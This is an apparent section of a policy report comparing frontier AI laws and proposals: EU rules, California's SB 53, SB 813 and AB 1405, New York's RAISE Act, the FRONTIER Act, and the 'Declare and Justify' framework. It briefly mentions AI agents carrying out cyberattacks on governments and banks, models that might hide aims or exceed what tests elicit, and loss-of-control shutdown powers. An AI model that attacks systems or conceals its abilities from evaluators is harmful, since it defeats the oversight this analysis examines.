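The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter defines tiers of risk and promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also promises to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. While so few evaluators exist, a company could use the second exception quite often, although it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

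Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model in Europe. The law combines a duty to test with a power to intervene after release. This approach works only if the company can withdraw the product, which is impossible once it has published a model's weights because nobody can recall the copies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It also creates a channel for reporting safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce (Governor of California, 2025). Developers also have to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The state sees these assessments, but they are exempt from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary.

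A large developer has to comply with its published framework, as an analysis by the California State Assembly notes. This makes the company's own promises enforceable. But the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, and it has a legal incentive to promise little in the first place.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes. The European maximum for that company would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. If releasing a model two weeks early raised revenue by 1% over those two weeks, the company would gain about $7.7 million, well above the Californian fine for one violation. The Californian law probably works better through lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation than through its fines.

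California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect companies to grade their own homework, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. AB 1405 instead regulates the auditors, who from January 2029 must register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law. They may not assess their own earlier work and must keep their reports for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations". Developers' main reason to use these organizations is that an audit can reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

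The state is trying to move faster than these laws require. An executive order of 18 September directs officials to publish criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The auditors will check compliance with the state's safeguards, so a company with a dangerous model could pass the audit if those safeguards are weak.

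The first of these audits is also more than a year away. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028, and about 76-fold by January 2029, when California's auditors must register. The auditors will then be examining models very different from the ones legislators had in mind.

### What California's experts proposed

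In his September order, Newsom also asked four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, for advice on stronger laws. State agencies consulted them on a report that was due on 16 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent verification during training, development and deployment. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

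Verifiers would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to verifiers, so that companies would no longer choose their own. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Contractors and former employees would gain protection as whistleblowers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, which would help where a company had removed the most worrying parts of a public report.

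The proposal that got the most attention would let officials shut models down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. A shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

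This emergency power would rarely help with an ordinary bad test result. Heron's 14 break-ins show a dangerous ability, but they are not evidence of an imminent catastrophe. If a verifier then found Heron's safeguards inadequate, the state would need to show that the company had broken a baseline standard, and the new law would have to specify whether breaking one blocks a release. Without such a rule, California would have compulsory audits and an emergency power, but no way to block a release over a less urgent failure.

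The proposals are not yet law. The California Legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on incident reporting and shutdown powers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from January 2026, according to the Legislature's summary, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Other proposals would require AI companies to get approval. A ballot measure described by the California Legislative Analyst's Office would create a commission to certify frontier companies each year, with limited power to delay increases in their models' capabilities. In Congress, Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval for their charters.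 Her plan would give evaluations real force, but politics could influence Congress's votes on large companies as much as test results do.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Congress had passed no frontier safety law by December. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July and has sponsors in both parties. The duties it would impose depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about those models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

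The original bill would also have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her version would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

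The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers, but the president is a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The dispute over state laws affects how strong audits will be. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said companies needed one national standard and warned that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of a state. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI". A single federal standard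 would also be simpler for auditors. But if Congress set a weak standard and blocked stricter state laws, it could cancel Illinois's audits before they begin.

The White House has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break its commitment without breaking the law.

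### Did voluntary policies harden into law?

In 2023, Hubinger described a path in which governments would make companies' promises to stop scaling legally binding. He thought this would be easy once most of the industry had made the commitment, because governments would only have to impose it on the remaining companies.

Hubinger expected voluntary policies to ease the way for legislation, and this has partly happened. SB 53 requires large developers to have the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing, and the European Code builds on the same idea. Rebecca Kern, a policy journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast, expects the industry to put up less resistance to a federal law modelled on the New York and Illinois laws, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape them. But companies most readily accept duties that they already perform, and the American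 laws require a safety policy while leaving out the commitment to stop.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It replaced its original policy with one based on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

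Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that capability tests often gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade others of a danger, and that governments had been slow to act. It thought no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model against theft by a powerful state.

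These reasons are plausible and also good arguments for a law, because a company that cannot pause alone could do so if its rivals had to pause too. But SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pledge, and none of the American state laws would have replaced it with a legal duty to pause. The remaining condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because they would have to know how advanced each company's unreleased models are.

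Political opposition has stopped or weakened other laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia intends to bring it back. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

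Incidents contributed at least as much as companies' policies to this autumn's push for stricter rules. Newsom called in his experts after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies. If legislators act mainly after incidents, they will act too late on any danger whose first incident is a catastrophe.

So far, Hubinger has been right that voluntary policies would serve as a template for legislation, but mostly wrong about which parts would become binding. Europe has come closer to his forecast than the United States because the European regulator can take a model off the market. Nobody has reached his final stage, in which companies must prove that a powerful model has no hidden aims. Current methods for examining a model's internal activity cannot provide that proof.

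### Making developers defend their assumptions

*Declare and Justify*, which Barnett and Thiergart also wrote, proposes a duty that none of the American state laws contains. A developer that cites tests as evidence of safety would have to list the assumptions that connect the tests to its conclusion and justify each one. Independent experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless doing so would be dangerous, for example by alerting criminals to a new kind of attack.

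For a model that already exists, the paper identifies three main assumptions. The table shows how well a developer could justify each one.

| Assumption | If a person misuses the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant way to cause harm | Possible with expert help, but hard if the attacker is a state | Much harder, because a model may notice methods that people miss |
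| A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one | Possible if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it, because a model may succeed by a method the task does not cover |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Possible if testers have better access than the public | No clear way to justify it at present |

A developer that wants to build a more powerful model has to justify seven assumptions. Three of them apply the same questions to the next model's threats and to tests for precursors, which are easier abilities expected to appear before the dangerous one. The other four concern the forecast. They are that the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors, that the gap between the two is large enough for the developer to stop in time, that the developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable,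 and that its predictions are accurate.

Such an assumption can fail when the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability is smaller than the increase in compute between tests. Suppose a precursor to dangerous hacking appears at a certain amount of training compute, and the dangerous ability appears at three times that amount. The developer tests a model just below the first level and finds nothing, then trains the next model with four times as much compute. When it tests that model, it finds both the precursor and the dangerous ability, so the warning has come too late. The paper adds that nobody can reliably predict the size of the gap, or even whether there will be one.

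*Declare and Justify* proposes halting development in two cases. The first is when tests show a sufficiently high probability that a model is dangerous, or that a future model will be dangerous before adequate security is ready. The halt has to cover development as well as release because even an unreleased model can cause harm. The second case is when the developer fails to justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. Unless those assumptions are justified, a test result shows only how the model did on that test. If companies could proceed anyway, they would have less reason to investigate the assumptions they were least sure of.

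Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 relied on the assumption that automation would reach AI research before biology or hacking, and METR pointed this out only months after the release. Under *Declare and Justify*, Anthropic would have had to state the assumption and defend it to reviewers before relying on it.

The proposal may demand too much. According to the paper, developers cannot currently justify several assumptions about models that act on their own. A strict regulator would therefore have to halt much of the work at the frontier, while a lenient one could accept a few paragraphs of reassurance. A legislature could avoid both outcomes by requiring the list and the outside review for every frontier model, but a halt only for models above a capability threshold. The declarations for weaker models would give reviewers practice and show which assumptions most need research.

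### Objections and replies

Some critics fear that legislation would make immature tests hard to replace. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, agrees that even perfect rules would not work if they were fixed in law. Fathom (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act for setting a general standard that catastrophic risk be adequately mitigated, and for letting licensed verifiers compete to find better ways to test whether that standard is met. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

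This answers the objection to fixed benchmarks, but competition may also favour lenient verifiers if developers choose their own verifiers. Bad verification would be very slow to show up in results. If a verifier approved models with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without one, and its record would then look as good as a careful rival's. The government would therefore need to recheck verifiers' work.

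Another worry is that companies will focus on complying with the law instead of investigating their systems. Matt O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that legal requirements encourage companies to do the minimum and can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

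Requiring companies to justify their conclusions in writing, as *Declare and Justify* proposes, has an advantage over a checklist. A company can easily confirm that it ran a hacking test, but it has to think harder to explain why a model that failed the test could not hack a real network. The advantage depends on outside reviewers having the time and authority to reject bad answers, such as a standard paragraph copied from the last report.

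In May 2026, the White House was considering a plan for officials to examine new AI models before release, possibly without the power to block them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also noted that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact.

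Supporters of the newer bills largely accept this criticism and want to add consequences. Fathom called the FRONTIER Act a starting point and asked for powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revision would provide such a power. A review without a veto can still be useful, because officials learn what models can do and gain experience they would need under a stricter law. But such a review cannot satisfy the sixth premise, because a developer can ignore the findings.

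### Liability and limits on computing

Liability law would make developers pay for harm without requiring a regulator to choose a test or a threshold. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Companies that expect to lose such cases have a reason to look for dangers that no law lists.

However, compensation comes after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has. If releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is only $5 million, and it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could cover.

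Evaluations would also serve as evidence in liability cases. A court deciding whether a developer was careless will want to know what the developer tested and whether anyone checked the results. SB 813 ties evaluations more closely to liability by allowing an audit to reduce it. This rewards companies for inviting scrutiny if the audit is good, but a poor audit gives a company legal protection without making its model any safer.

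Limits on computing power could work before any harm occurs. A regulator can count chips and measure electricity use without testing any model. But a cap on training compute would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it would weaken as developers found more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow models as capable as those that had once needed 9 × 10²⁶.

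California's proposed limits on recursive self-improvement would be narrower. Under the November report's proposal, developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that automation. Officials could enforce a limit on that computing without first deciding whether a particular model was aligned. They would still need evidence to set the limit, and it would not bind developers in other countries.
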